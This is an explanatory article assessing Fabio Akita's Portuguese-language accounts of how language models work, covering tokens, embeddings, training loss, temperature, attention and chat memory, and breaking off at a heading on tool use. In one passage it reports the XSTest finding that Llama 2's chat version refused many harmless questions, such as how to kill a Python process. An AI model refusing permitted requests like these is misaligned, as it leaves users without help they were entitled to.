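# Fabio Akita's Portuguese-language explanations of how ChatGPT and other language models work

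## What has Akita published about how language models work?

Fabio Akita is a Brazilian programmer who writes the blog AkitaOnRails and made Akitando, a Portuguese-language YouTube channel about programming and the computer industry. Some of this work explains language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far, and writes an answer one piece at a time. Akita explained this mechanism in a June 2023 video and has returned to it in blog posts and long podcast interviews. He concludes from it that a text generator of this kind, however useful, is not intelligent.

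Akita is a computer science graduate who has programmed since the early 1990s, according to the biography on his blog. He started blogging in 2006 to promote Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites in the programming language Ruby, and wrote one of the first books about it in Brazilian Portuguese. Costa (2010), in *RailsConf 2010*, called him "a great evangelist of this movement" and mentioned that he interviewed well-known members of the community at every conference he attended. He organised RubyConf Brasil from 2008 to 2016, according to both the biography and his RubyEvents speaker profile, *Fabio Akita*. In 2011 he co-founded Codeminer 42, a consultancy that supplies programmers to American companies. His YouTube videos date from the end of 2018 to the beginning of 2024, according to a note he posted in February 2026 on the code-sharing site GitHub. The biography says the channel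 began when Covid-19 came along, but his file of reference links for episode 66 is dated 6 November 2019, before the pandemic. By his own count, the channel passed 500,000 subscribers in mid-2025, more than a year after he stopped adding to it.

### The ideas behind the explanations

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The multipliers are the network's weights, also called parameters. In *LLM Hello World*, Akita (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 70B, a large model that Meta lets people download. It has 70 billion weights, split into 30 files of around 4.5 gigabytes each, or about 135 gigabytes in all. These figures are consistent with two bytes per weight, which is common.

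The text has to become numbers before any of this can happen. The first step is to cut it into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. *Build your own GPT*, a programming tutorial from pomb.us, explains that tokens can be characters, words or something in between, and that a model like GPT-4 has around 100,000 different ones.

Given the unfinished Portuguese sentence *O gato subiu no …* ("The cat climbed onto the …"), a model might assign a probability of 55 percent to *telhado* (roof), 25 percent to *muro* (wall), 12 percent to *sofá* and the remaining 8 percent to all the other tokens in its vocabulary. These figures are invented, and the example treats each word as a single token. A program that always takes the most likely token will write *telhado*, while one that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities will write *muro* one time in four. Either way, the program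 appends the chosen word to the sentence and runs the calculation again to get the next token, which might be a full stop.

The same sentence shows the difference between training and inference. In training, the text already contains the ending. If it reads *O gato subiu no muro*, the training program compares the model's 25 percent for *muro* with the actual word and shifts the weights very slightly so that *muro* would get a little more next time. It does this over an enormous amount of text. Inference happens afterwards, when someone uses the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and only the text grows. This process is called autoregressive, which *Understanding Language Model Mechanisms Through the MicroGPT Framework* explains as using previously generated tokens as input to predict the next one. Akita tells his readers that the model's files are read-only and that nothing a user types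 into a chat alters them.

### The videos, 2020 to 2023

Akita took up language models before most of the public had heard of them. Episode 83 of Akitando, which Akita published on 28 August 2020, answers viewers' questions about which courses to take, about tools for building software with little code, and about GPT-3, the model that OpenAI had released that year. ChatGPT was still more than two years away. Episode 84 followed in September. It takes apart the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, and in doing so, by Akita's summary on the blog, it explains machine learning and Bayesian reasoning. (He gave the film five out of ten.)

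The main video is episode 142, "Entendendo COMO ChatGPT Funciona - Rodando sua Própria IA" ("Understanding HOW ChatGPT Works - Running Your Own AI"). Akita posted it on the blog on 19 June 2023, less than seven months after ChatGPT's launch. According to the blog's summary, he ran Vicuna 30B, a chat model with about 30 billion weights, on his own machine and showed how transformers, the network design behind ChatGPT, use probabilities to generate text. The summary also mentions limits of context, cost and scale, and concludes that such models help with work but are not AGI (artificial general intelligence) and do not replace programmers. The video seems to be aimed at working or aspiring programmers, since Akita describes the whole channel as what a programmer needs to know for a lasting career.

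This account of the video relies on that short summary and on Akita's later descriptions, because the full script has not turned up. Neither source is ideal. The summary is undated, so its wording may be later than 2023, and the most informative later description comes from a post in which Akita is defending himself. In that post, *RANT*, Akita (2026) recalls that the video explained the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. He says it also covered ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned a user's sentences back into questions by matching keywords. He credits ELIZA with having passed the test, which is generous. Some users did respond to ELIZA as if it were a person, but that doesn't show it could fool a questioner who was trying to catch it out. The example still suits his purpose of showing how little it takes for people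 to see a mind in a machine.

In 2025 Akita was sending readers to his "AI playlist" for the fuller explanation. The closest thing to a list of its contents is the blog's machine-learning tag, where Akita lists videos 84, 140 and 142. Only episode 142 is mainly about a language model. Episode 140, from April 2023, goes through the code Twitter had published for its recommendations and uses it to introduce graphs, the mathematics of networks of connected points. Akita says he used AI to write the code for another video, "16 Languages in 16 Days", from late 2023, and that he had been programming this way since early that year, so he was a regular user of the tools as well as a sceptic about AGI.

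### Posts and interviews since 2025

After his channel ended, Akita continued his explanations in writing. He published *LLM Hello World* on 25 April 2025, under the Portuguese title "Hello World de LLM: criando seu próprio chat de I.A. que roda local". The post is written for programmers and runs to more than 4,000 words, including code. It is named after the simple first program that beginners write in a new language. Its lesson is that "GPTs are not magic", which Akita supports with Tiny Qwen CLI, a small chat program he built for teaching around one of the downloadable Qwen models. The post covers, in order, how a model is trained, how it generates text, the context window (the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once), and agents, which he presents as small outside programs that carry out commands the model has written.

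In this post, Akita calls his account of training "ABSURDLY rough" and says that he has squeezed dozens of papers into half a dozen paragraphs. Some of what an expert would object to is therefore simplification that he has acknowledged. He gives no such warning about other statements in the post, and a reader can fairly expect those to be accurate.

Several narrower posts came out in the same weeks. Akita's own list includes one on the settings that control how a program picks the next token, and another, from May, arguing against the idea that language models will keep improving exponentially. Two more describe attempts to teach an existing model a recent version of the programming language Zig by further training. The first was a partial success at best, because the model's answers now included the claim that it knew the new version but still contained invented details. For the second he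 rented a much more powerful graphics processor, and still got no usable code. These are the only posts from that spring in which he trains anything. In the others he runs models that companies had already trained, so almost all his first-hand experience at this stage was with inference.

The best-known spoken version is his interview on Flow, a general-interest Brazilian podcast, on 13 June 2025. Akita lists Flow and Inteligência Ltda. among the podcasts he joined in 2024 and 2025. According to Akita, the Flow conversation opens with the alarm over *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, and with claims by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AGI was close. He then spends hours on the history of the field and on how a model calculates the next token. Flow's audience is much wider than his channel's, which may be why he started with topics in the news.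 He says the argument took him four hours "in each video", a round figure that seems to cover the podcasts and perhaps some of his own episodes.

Five days after the interview, Akita restated one part of it in writing. *AGI or Skynet Isn't Coming Anytime Soon* (Akita, 2025) compares believing the head of an AI company about AGI to believing a drug dealer who recommends cocaine for your health. The comparison is about motive and doesn't depend on how the models work. He also complains that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited AI with 30 percent of the company's code without explaining which 30 percent. In a separate argument based on how language models work, he concludes that their current design cannot reach AGI.

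*RANT*, dated 24 February 2026, is a reply of about 3,000 words to people who thought that Akita had changed sides. By then he was regularly publishing projects he had written with AI. He says that everything in his recent videos and podcasts stands. He still calls the models "glorified text generators" and still holds that AGI is out of reach with today's technology. He thinks this is compatible with liking the tools, since a spelling corrector is also useful without being intelligent. He acknowledges that his practical advice has changed. Until 2025 he thought that the models made too many errors for him to recommend them to amateurs for daily work, but in 2026 he found them right more often than wrong and trusted them without checking every step. His claim of consistency therefore covers his explanation of how the models work and his conclusion on AGI, but not his view of how well they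 program, which he revised as evidence came in.

Since then he has written a great deal more. Akita had 79 posts under the blog's tag for language models by October 2026, and 67 of them date from that year. Most compare models on programming tasks and explain little about how they work. Three from the autumn do add to the explanations:

- "The Limits of LLMs" (September 2026) argues that models reproduce what exists in public and do badly where there is nothing public to learn from, as with the source code of proprietary software.
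- "LLMs + Agents = competent enough" (October 2026) credits the progress of 2025 and 2026 mostly to the software around the models, such as the programs that let them use tools, and much less to better models.
- "I Trained My Own AI Model" (October 2026) reports on a model that he trained from scratch, starting from a 200-line teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

The last of these gave Akita the practical experience of training a model that he had lacked, though it doesn't show whether he had the details right in 2023 or 2025. He trained the model on 10 billion tokens, which took 137 hours on a single graphics card and cost at most about 80 reais in electricity. It has 337 million weights, about 1/200 as many as Llama 3 70B. It got 58 of 100 simple Python functions right and scored zero on tasks that required it to act inside a software project. He presents it as a study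 exercise.

Brazilian developers and researchers seem to have published no substantial response to these explanations. The little that is known about their reception comes from Akita himself. In *RANT*, he quotes unnamed critics who complained that he had said AI would never be any good, that he hated it, and that it was a bubble about to burst. He blames short clips cut from the interviews, and says that after the first podcast he kept telling audiences that he liked these tools.

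## Is his account of tokens, vectors and training correct?

Akita describes the outline of training correctly, but he gets several details wrong and leaves out the main training task, predicting the next token. His fullest written account, which is admittedly rough, is in the April 2025 post *LLM Hello World*. The blog's summary of episode 142 covers neither tokens nor training, so mistakes in the post are not evidence of mistakes in the video.

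### Tokens

Akita compares tokenising to breaking words into syllables, which is a harmless simplification, but he is wrong to add that "the correct term is n-grams". An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring items, so the two-letter n-grams of *gatos* ("cats") are *ga*, *at*, *to* and *os*, which overlap and are all the same length. A model's tokens vary in length and do not overlap.

Most current models get their tokens from some version of byte pair encoding. It began as a compression method, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2016). The program starts with single characters, counts which two neighbours occur together most often, joins them into a new unit and counts again. Suppose the text contains *gato* (male cat) five times, *gatos* three times, *pato* (duck) four times and *gata* (female cat)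 twice:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + t | 14 | g·at·o, g·at·o·s, p·at·o, g·at·a |
| 2 | at + o | 12 | g·ato, g·ato·s, p·ato, g·at·a |
| 3 | g + ato | 8 | gato, gato·s, p·ato, g·at·a |

*Gatos* is now *gato* plus *s*, which happens to match the grammar. *Pato* is *p* plus *ato*, which cuts across its syllables (*pa-to*), because the program merges by frequency alone. For GPT-2, OpenAI started from the 256 possible values of a byte and made 50,000 merges. Adding one end-of-text marker gives 50,257 tokens. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (Thomas, 2025) uses the same vocabulary for a model of GPT-2's size.

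Akita's slip is understandable, since the method does count neighbouring pairs. But "n-gram" also refers to an older kind of language model, which estimates the next word by counting which words followed the last few in its training text. A reader who looks up the term will find these older models, which neural networks have replaced.

### Vectors and tensors

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that Akita describes as a position in a space of thousands or millions of dimensions. Thousands is right for a large model, but millions is far too many. Each vector has 768 numbers in Thomas's small model and 8,192 in Llama 3 70B, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

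Akita uses the famous example KING − MAN + WOMAN = QUEEN to show that these positions carry meaning. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published it in 2013, and it became widely known through word2vec, the program they released that year. Word2vec trains a small network to predict words from their neighbours, or neighbours from words, so words used in similar surroundings get similar vectors. It is a common way to introduce embeddings, and Hirata (2023) also uses it in *Transformers*, slides for a deep-learning course at the University of São Paulo.

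The equals sign is too strong, though. The sum gives a new point in the space, and a program then looks for the nearest word. In *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2020), Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot pointed out that the standard programs exclude the three input words. Without that rule, the nearest word is often *king* itself. Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional space, that *king* is at (9, 1), *man* at (1, 1), *woman* at (1, 3) and *queen* at (8, 6). The sum is (9, 3), which is 2 units from *king* and about 3.2 from *queen*. The step from *man* to *woman* goes in the right direction but is too short to reach *queen*. Akita is still right that the pattern is no accident, because training did produce that direction, but it isn't exact arithmetic on meanings.

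A larger omission in Akita's account of training is the difference between word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, and a transformer, which changes the vector as it works. The Portuguese word *banco* can mean a bank or a bench. If it is a single token, it enters the network with the same vector in *pedi um empréstimo ao banco* ("I asked the bank for a loan") and in *sentei-me no banco* ("I sat down on the bench"). Attention in each layer then adds information from the earlier words, so the two vectors differ by the time they leave the network. Akita mentions attention only later in the post, when he discusses generation, so his account of training gives the impression that a single fixed vector holds a word's meaning.

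He also makes a mistake about tensors, the general name for arrays of numbers, while explicitly teaching the terminology. He correctly explains that a single number has order 0, a vector order 1 and a matrix order 2, but then says that the orders in a language model go up to millions. He seems to have confused the number of axes with their length. The order is the number of axes, however long each one is, so a vector of a million numbers still has order 1. A tensor with a million axes, even with only two positions on each, would hold 2 to the power of 1,000,000 numbers, which no computer could store. The weights of a language model are mostly matrices, and the working data during a calculation usually has three or four axes. Akita's own test code in the same post builds tensors of 2 × 4 × 8 × 16, which have order 4 and hold 1,024 numbers.

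### How training changes the weights

Akita says training moves the vectors around as more text comes in and keeps finding relationships between tokens. He doesn't say what makes one position better than another, because he leaves out the prediction task. Other introductions in Portuguese explain it, including *Grandes modelos de linguagem, explicados com o mínimo de matemática e jargão*, by Lee and Trott, and *Modelos de linguagem* (2023), a chapter of a Brazilian textbook by Paes, Vianna and Rodrigues.

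The sentence about the cat shows how the task produces learning. The model gave *muro* (wall) a probability of 25 percent, and *muro* was the word in the text. The training program turns this into a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

loss = −ln(0.25) ≈ 1.39

A probability of 100 percent would have given a loss of zero, and 1 percent would have given a loss of about 4.6. In *O modelo estatístico por trás dos Modelos de Linguagem Modernos*, Patriota describes training as estimating parameters from a likelihood function. The two descriptions agree because the weights that give the lowest total loss also make the training text most probable.

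Next, the program calculates the gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if each number changed slightly. For each score that the model converts into a probability, the gradient is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. That gives −0.75 for *muro*, 0.55 for *telhado* (roof), 0.12 for *sofá* and 0.08 for the rest, treated here as a single token. The program moves each score a small step in the opposite direction. If the step is a tenth of the gradient, *muro* rises from 25 to about 27.3 percent, *telhado* falls from 55 to about 52.7, and the loss drops to 1.30. In a real network the scores depend on the weights, so the program works backwards through the layers, finds a gradient for every weight and adjusts them all. It averages over many passages at once and takes much smaller steps.

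Akita's explanation of the cost doesn't fit this procedure. He writes that each new token requires going back through the tokens already computed and recalculating a large share of them. The training program adjusts weights that all tokens share, which changes how the network will handle every later text, and it keeps no store of finished tokens to recalculate. He may be confusing training with attention, where the calculation for one token uses the tokens before it.

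Akita is right that training is expensive, but the reason is the number of multiplications. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each training token. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-weight model needed roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Thomas cites OpenAI's estimate of four characters per token, which makes 15 trillion tokens about 60 terabytes of text. Akita mentions both petabytes and terabytes, and terabytes is the better figure for the text the model finally trains on. By the same estimate, the 10 billion tokens Akita used for his own model in 2026 come to about 40 gigabytes, the amount OpenAI reported for GPT-2.

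His account improved quickly. In *Teaching the Latest Zig to Your LLM* (2025), posted eight days after *LLM Hello World*, he correctly defines the learning rate as the setting for how far the weights move. He also explains that too high a rate makes the model lose what it had learned before, and that too many passes over a small text make it memorise the text and copy it out. He names the loss function and gradients as things a reader would have to study, and admits that he hasn't studied the training settings enough himself.

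### What the finished file contains

According to *LLM Hello World*, training ends with "a huge file of vectors", which Akita calls a vector space model. That term belongs to text search, where a program represents documents and queries as vectors and compares them. (He uses it in that sense in the Zig post.) The token vectors are in the model's file, but they take up little of it. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a width of 8,192:

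128,000 × 8,192 ≈ 1.05 billion weights

That is 1.5 percent of 70 billion. A second table of the same size converts the network's final vectors into scores for the next token, which brings the share to about 3 percent. Nearly all the other weights are in matrices that transform the vectors as they pass through the layers. Akita's description fits small models better. In Thomas's model, 50,257 × 768 comes to 38.6 million weights, or 24 percent of the 163 million total. Any matrix is a stack of vectors, so the phrase is defensible in a trivial sense, but it suggests that the file mostly stores word positions, when most of it is weights for processing them. A few lines later Akita describes the parameters better, as weights and biases of the computations.

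Some of his model sizes are also unreliable. He states as fact that "GPT o4" has 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI had no model of that name, though in April 2025 it offered GPT-4o and o4-mini. The number matches an unconfirmed estimate for the original GPT-4 that had circulated since a leak in 2023. OpenAI declined to publish that model's size in its technical report.

In the same post, he gives three different sizes for the model he ran himself. He describes it in the prose as a 70-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 Coder, but the largest version had 32 billion. One piece of code loads the 32-billion version, and the settings name the 14-billion version. He was almost certainly running the 14-billion version, because he reports six files of 5 gigabytes each, and 30 gigabytes at two bytes per weight is about 15 billion weights.

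These slips don't damage Akita's main argument about size, which is that a larger parameter count doesn't guarantee better answers, because the data and training matter too. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) provides good evidence for this. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, trained on more than four times as much text, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Akita gives no evidence for his more specific claim that size makes little difference much above 300 billion parameters.

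### From text predictor to assistant

Everything so far is pre-training, which produces a program that continues text. Given a question, it might continue with four more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example conversations, with the same kind of loss as before. Often, people then compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answers, and training rewards the ones that pass.

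*LLM Hello World* only mentions fine-tuning and safety training in a list of things that affect quality. In the Zig post, Akita describes the first step of post-training, imagining hundreds of people at OpenAI writing questions and the answers they want. He leaves out post-training that uses comparisons between answers or automatic checks, and concludes that a model contains millions of "PRE-PROGRAMMED ANSWERS". This is misleading because training on an example shifts weights that also affect other questions, so a model can follow the pattern of the examples in answers that nobody wrote. Models do sometimes repeat memorised answers, but that is not how they normally produce them. By October 2026 Akita had trained a model from scratch on a small scale, with pre-training and then fine-tuning on examples, according to *#machine-learning*, his blog's list of posts under that tag.

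In the 2025 post he also remarks in passing that safety training usually makes answers worse. It sometimes does, but he cites nothing that would support "usually". For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues wrote harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, and the chat version of Llama 2 refused many of them. The broader evidence is mixed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that post-training lowered scores on some reading and translation tests, and that mixing ordinary text back into the training reversed much of the loss. People nevertheless preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter post-trained model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That training aimed at helpfulness as well as safety, so these results don't show the effect of safety training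 alone.

### His attempt to teach a model Zig

In May 2025, Akita used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model released a few days earlier, for the first of his two Zig experiments. Before the training, the model gave 0.11 or 0.12 as the newest Zig version it had information on, while the current version was 0.14. He used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the correction can be the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

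He collected almost 900 kilobytes of documentation, release notes and example code. He added 8.3 kilobytes of questions with the answers he wanted, including that the model knew version 0.14, and repeated them to give them more influence. Five passes through the data took over an hour on his graphics card, and he ran the training at least four times.

The model's new answer claimed knowledge of Zig 0.14.0 and gave the function @hasDecl as an example of what had changed, but Zig had had that function for years. Akita also asked about a real change in 0.14, which lets @splat fill an array with copies of one value. The model wrongly described it as a way to unpack an array. He suspected that this explanation was invented, though he didn't know Zig well enough to be sure. He concluded that he had trained the model to claim it knew the new version without teaching it what was in it, and the two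 wrong answers support this.

He doesn't apply the lesson to the rest of the post. Near the beginning, he asks several commercial models how recent their training data is and takes their replies at face value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply was the start of 2023, but Google gives the model's cutoff as January 2025.

For the second attempt, in *Final Attempt to Train an LLM with LoRA* (2025), Akita trained the 32-billion-parameter version for five or six hours on a rented processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, at 3 dollars an hour. This time the model explained @splat correctly. But when he asked for a small chat program, it kept generating text until it reached its length limit. He guessed that he had trained it on very long texts without marking where each one ended. Missing end markers are a plausible cause, since a model stops by predicting one. It is more doubtful that the texts were long, because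 the loading command in his published code treats each line of a text file as a separate example by default. The model was therefore probably trained on the documentation as thousands of unconnected lines. With the training data in that state, the two attempts are weak evidence about whether fine-tuning can teach a model a new version of a language.

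## Is his account of how a model produces an answer correct?

Akita correctly describes the basic loop, in which the model adds one token at a time to its answer. He is much less reliable on how models handle long texts and on what happens to people's chats.

Akita has demonstrated the process twice on his own hardware. He ran Vicuna 30B at home for episode 142, according to the blog's summary. Students at Berkeley had made Vicuna by further training Meta's Llama on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted to the site ShareGPT, according to SuperDataScience's *Vicuña, Gorilla, Chatbot Arena and Socially Beneficial LLMs* (2023), a podcast with one of their professors. The Berkeley group's versions had 7 and 13 billion weights at the time, and its 33-billion version came out three days after the video, so Akita was probably running a model that hobbyists had trained in a similar way.

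The second demonstration is Tiny Qwen CLI, the teaching program from *LLM Hello World*. It keeps the conversation as a list of messages and has a Qwen2.5-Coder model continue the list each time the user types something.

### One token after another

Akita describes the loop most plainly in *RANT*, where he says the computer draws each new token "from a small group of probabilities". Evan Morikawa of OpenAI describes the same loop in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers.

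*Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) uses a film script to show how next-word prediction can produce a conversation. In the script, a person has asked an AI assistant something, but the assistant's reply is missing. A machine that predicts the next word can fill in the reply one word at a time. Chat programs do much the same, with special markers in the text to show who is speaking.

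Akita's description of a "small group" is also right for most chat programs. A setting called top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total. The program then draws from what is left. Drawing can be switched off, though, as in the first code example in *LLM Hello World*, which always takes the most likely token.

Akita exaggerates when he says that the computer recomputes everything after each token. In practice, it stores some of the results for earlier tokens and reuses them. He correctly explains this storage, called the KV cache, in *Testing Open Source and Commercial LLMs* (AkitaOnRails, 2026), posted about six weeks later.

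That later post has a mistake of its own about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Akita contrasts this with generating tokens from left to right, but models generate the intermediate steps in the same left-to-right loop. A few lines later, he correctly describes these steps as text the model writes to itself, which takes up time and memory like any other text. He also lists GPT OSS 20B among the models that can't write such steps, although OpenAI released it as a reasoning model.

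### Temperature

Tiny Qwen has its temperature set to 0.1, and Akita explains that a low value tends to make answers more "exact". Temperature is a number by which the program divides the model's scores before it turns them into probabilities. The function that does the conversion is called softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, which uses the same kind of exponential, though the physicist Stephen Wolfram knows of no physical connection. At temperature 1, the scores below produce the probabilities given earlier for the sentence about the cat. The last row again treats all other tokens as a single token.

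| Next token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *telhado* (roof) | 1.93 | 55% | 99.96% |
| *muro* (wall) | 1.14 | 25% | 0.04% |
| *sofá* | 0.41 | 12% | below 0.0001% |
| all others | 0 | 8% | below 0.0001% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the program writes *muro* about once in 2,700 attempts. The lower temperature makes the answers more repeatable, which is useful in a program that has to recognise commands in them, but it doesn't make them more accurate. If the cat was on the wall, the program is now wrong almost every time. Likewise, if a model's most likely answer contains an invented function, lowering the temperature makes that function appear more consistently.

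In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave several models multiple-choice problems and found no significant difference in performance between temperatures of 0 and 1. Qwen's developers advise against always taking the most likely token when Qwen3 is reasoning, because this can worsen the results and make the model repeat itself endlessly. Akita's word "exact" is therefore acceptable only if he means "less random".

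### Which model fits in 24 gigabytes?

Akita says he chose the 70-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder because it fits in the 24 gigabytes of memory on his graphics card. The developers' *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) lists no such version, and it wouldn't have fitted anyway, as multiplying the number of weights by the bytes for each one shows:

| Model | 16 bits (2 bytes) | 8 bits (1 byte) | 4 bits (half a byte) |
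|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (32.5 billion) | 65 GB | 32.5 GB | 16 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B (14.7 billion) | 29 GB | 15 GB | 7 GB |

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some precision. Tiny Qwen's settings specify 8 bits. Akita's 30-gigabyte download already suggested that he was using the 14-billion-parameter model, and the nearly 20 gigabytes of memory in use is consistent with that. At 8 bits, the model's weights leave about 5 gigabytes for the cache, working memory and any weights that stay at 16 bits. The 32-billion-parameter model could also have used less than 20 gigabytes at 4 bits, but its download would have been twice as large.

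By April 2026 Akita had this arithmetic right. On AkitaOnRails he says the weights of Qwen3 32B take up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 19 at 4 bits, and warns that they are only part of the total memory needed.

The wrong label matters to a reader who buys a graphics card on his advice, but the demonstration still works because a 14-billion-parameter model runs the same loop as a much larger one. The smaller model may not show fairly how good commercial models are. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the best models that run on a single top gaming card match what the leading models could do 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be somewhat longer because small models are more often tuned to particular tests.

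### Attention and long contexts

In *LLM Hello World*, Akita says that models handle very long contexts with sliding-window attention. He describes it as a search in which the program looks for what the user is asking about and slides its attention to the most relevant part of the text. This description is wrong, and he also confuses the technique with attention itself.

For each token, a transformer calculates three vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, then mixes their values according to how well the keys match. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula:

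Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of each key. Suppose the model has reached *banco* in *pedi um empréstimo ao banco* ("I asked the bank for a loan"), and each key has four numbers. Leaving out the small words, say the query for *banco* scores 4 against *empréstimo* (loan), 2 against *pedi* (I asked) and 0 against *banco* itself. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 67, 24 and 9 percent. Two thirds of the result comes from the word for a loan, which helps distinguish this *banco* from the *banco* that means "bench". Without the division, the scores would grow with the length of the keys, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token.

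This calculation is scaled dot-product attention (SDPA), the general method, and a sliding window restricts which tokens take part in it. Akita mistakenly presents SDPA as one way of doing sliding-window attention. Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, has a window of 4,096 tokens and does not search the text for the relevant passage. When it reaches token 20,000, each layer can draw directly only on tokens 15,905 to 20,000, whatever the user has asked. Older information can still arrive indirectly, because the tokens inside the window already carry some of it from earlier layers.

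Akita may have got the idea from a warning, shown when he loaded the model, that sliding-window attention was enabled but "not implemented for `sdpa`". He took this to mean that SDPA might be missing, but it meant that the software's SDPA code would ignore the window. Ignoring it did no harm, because Qwen's published settings for the model turn the window off. His program then reports that SDPA is available after checking only that PyTorch, the underlying software library, contains a function of that name. He also believes that SDPA improves the results, but PyTorch's function does the same calculation faster, with the same result apart from rounding.

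His claim that a model can't pay attention to everything at once is also false. Ordinary attention does this, but it takes a lot of computation. With 120,000 tokens, the limit in Tiny Qwen's settings, each attention calculation compares about 7.2 billion pairs of tokens, and a model performs many of these calculations in every layer. A sliding window of 4,096 tokens would cut this to about 480 million pairs. So sliding windows do reduce the computation needed for long contexts, and some models use them in some of their layers.

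Qwen reached a million tokens in a different way. Akita gives that number as the claimed limit of "this Qwen 2.5", but the claim was about two general-purpose models from January 2025. The coding model he was running handles up to about 131,000 tokens, and only 32,768 with its standard settings. According to the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained the longer models on progressively longer texts, up to about 262,000 tokens. They then changed how the model counts the distance between tokens, so that longer texts produce no distances greater than those used in training. To save time, they added sparse attention, a method that estimates which earlier tokens matter most and skips many of the others. Sparse attention is close to what Akita seems to have had in mind, but it is different from a sliding window.

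Memory sets a separate limit, which Akita left out in 2025 and explains well on AkitaOnRails in 2026. The KV cache holds the keys and values of every token so far:

memory = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values, the KV heads are the separate sets of them in each layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B has 48 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, each token takes 196,608 bytes. A context of 120,000 tokens would therefore need 23.6 gigabytes, nearly all the memory on Akita's card, before loading any weights. He invites readers to try raising the limit to a million, which would take almost 200 gigabytes. mitchross' *3090 LLM Optimization*, a hobbyist's guide, gives the practical rule that the usable context is the shorter of the length the model can handle and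 the length that fits in memory.

Akita also warns that in a long chat the model starts to "forget" the rules at the beginning, because the window has moved on. Users do see this happen, but his explanation doesn't apply to a model with its window turned off. Such a model can still access the rules until the chat program cuts or summarises the old messages, though it may use a long text unevenly. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions better when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the context than when it was in the middle.

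### What happens to a chat

Akita is right that chatting leaves a model's weights unchanged. But he also says that everything is thrown away at the end and that no ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude "will ever know anything about what you said to it". This is true of Tiny Qwen, which has no function for saving a conversation, but he was wrong about ChatGPT. OpenAI had introduced a memory feature in 2024, and on 10 April 2025, two weeks before his post, it began letting ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations.

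This kind of memory can work without changing the model's weights. The service stores notes or old chats and puts the relevant parts into the context of a new conversation, where the model processes them like any other text. Akita later built a similar tool, ai-memory (June 2026), which he says turns sessions with programming agents into a searchable collection of notes.

Chats can also affect the weights of a later model if the company trains it on them. OpenAI's policy lets it train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default. In 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, and it keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years. Google may also use Gemini conversations to improve its models, depending on the user's activity settings. Someone who relied on Akita's post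 to decide what to tell a chatbot could therefore disclose more than they meant to.

He thinks companies don't want this material because, he says, at least 90 percent of it is garbage and would only make a model worse. He offers no evidence for that figure. He does accept that chats have some use as examples of how to answer, and Vicuna, the model from his own video, got its conversational ability from chats of this kind. Researchers have since collected WildChat, a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4. They used it to turn Llama 2 into a chatbot, according to a description reposted by Armando Brito Mendes. Most chats may well be useless for training, but a company can filter those out and keep the rest.

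### How a text generator uses tools

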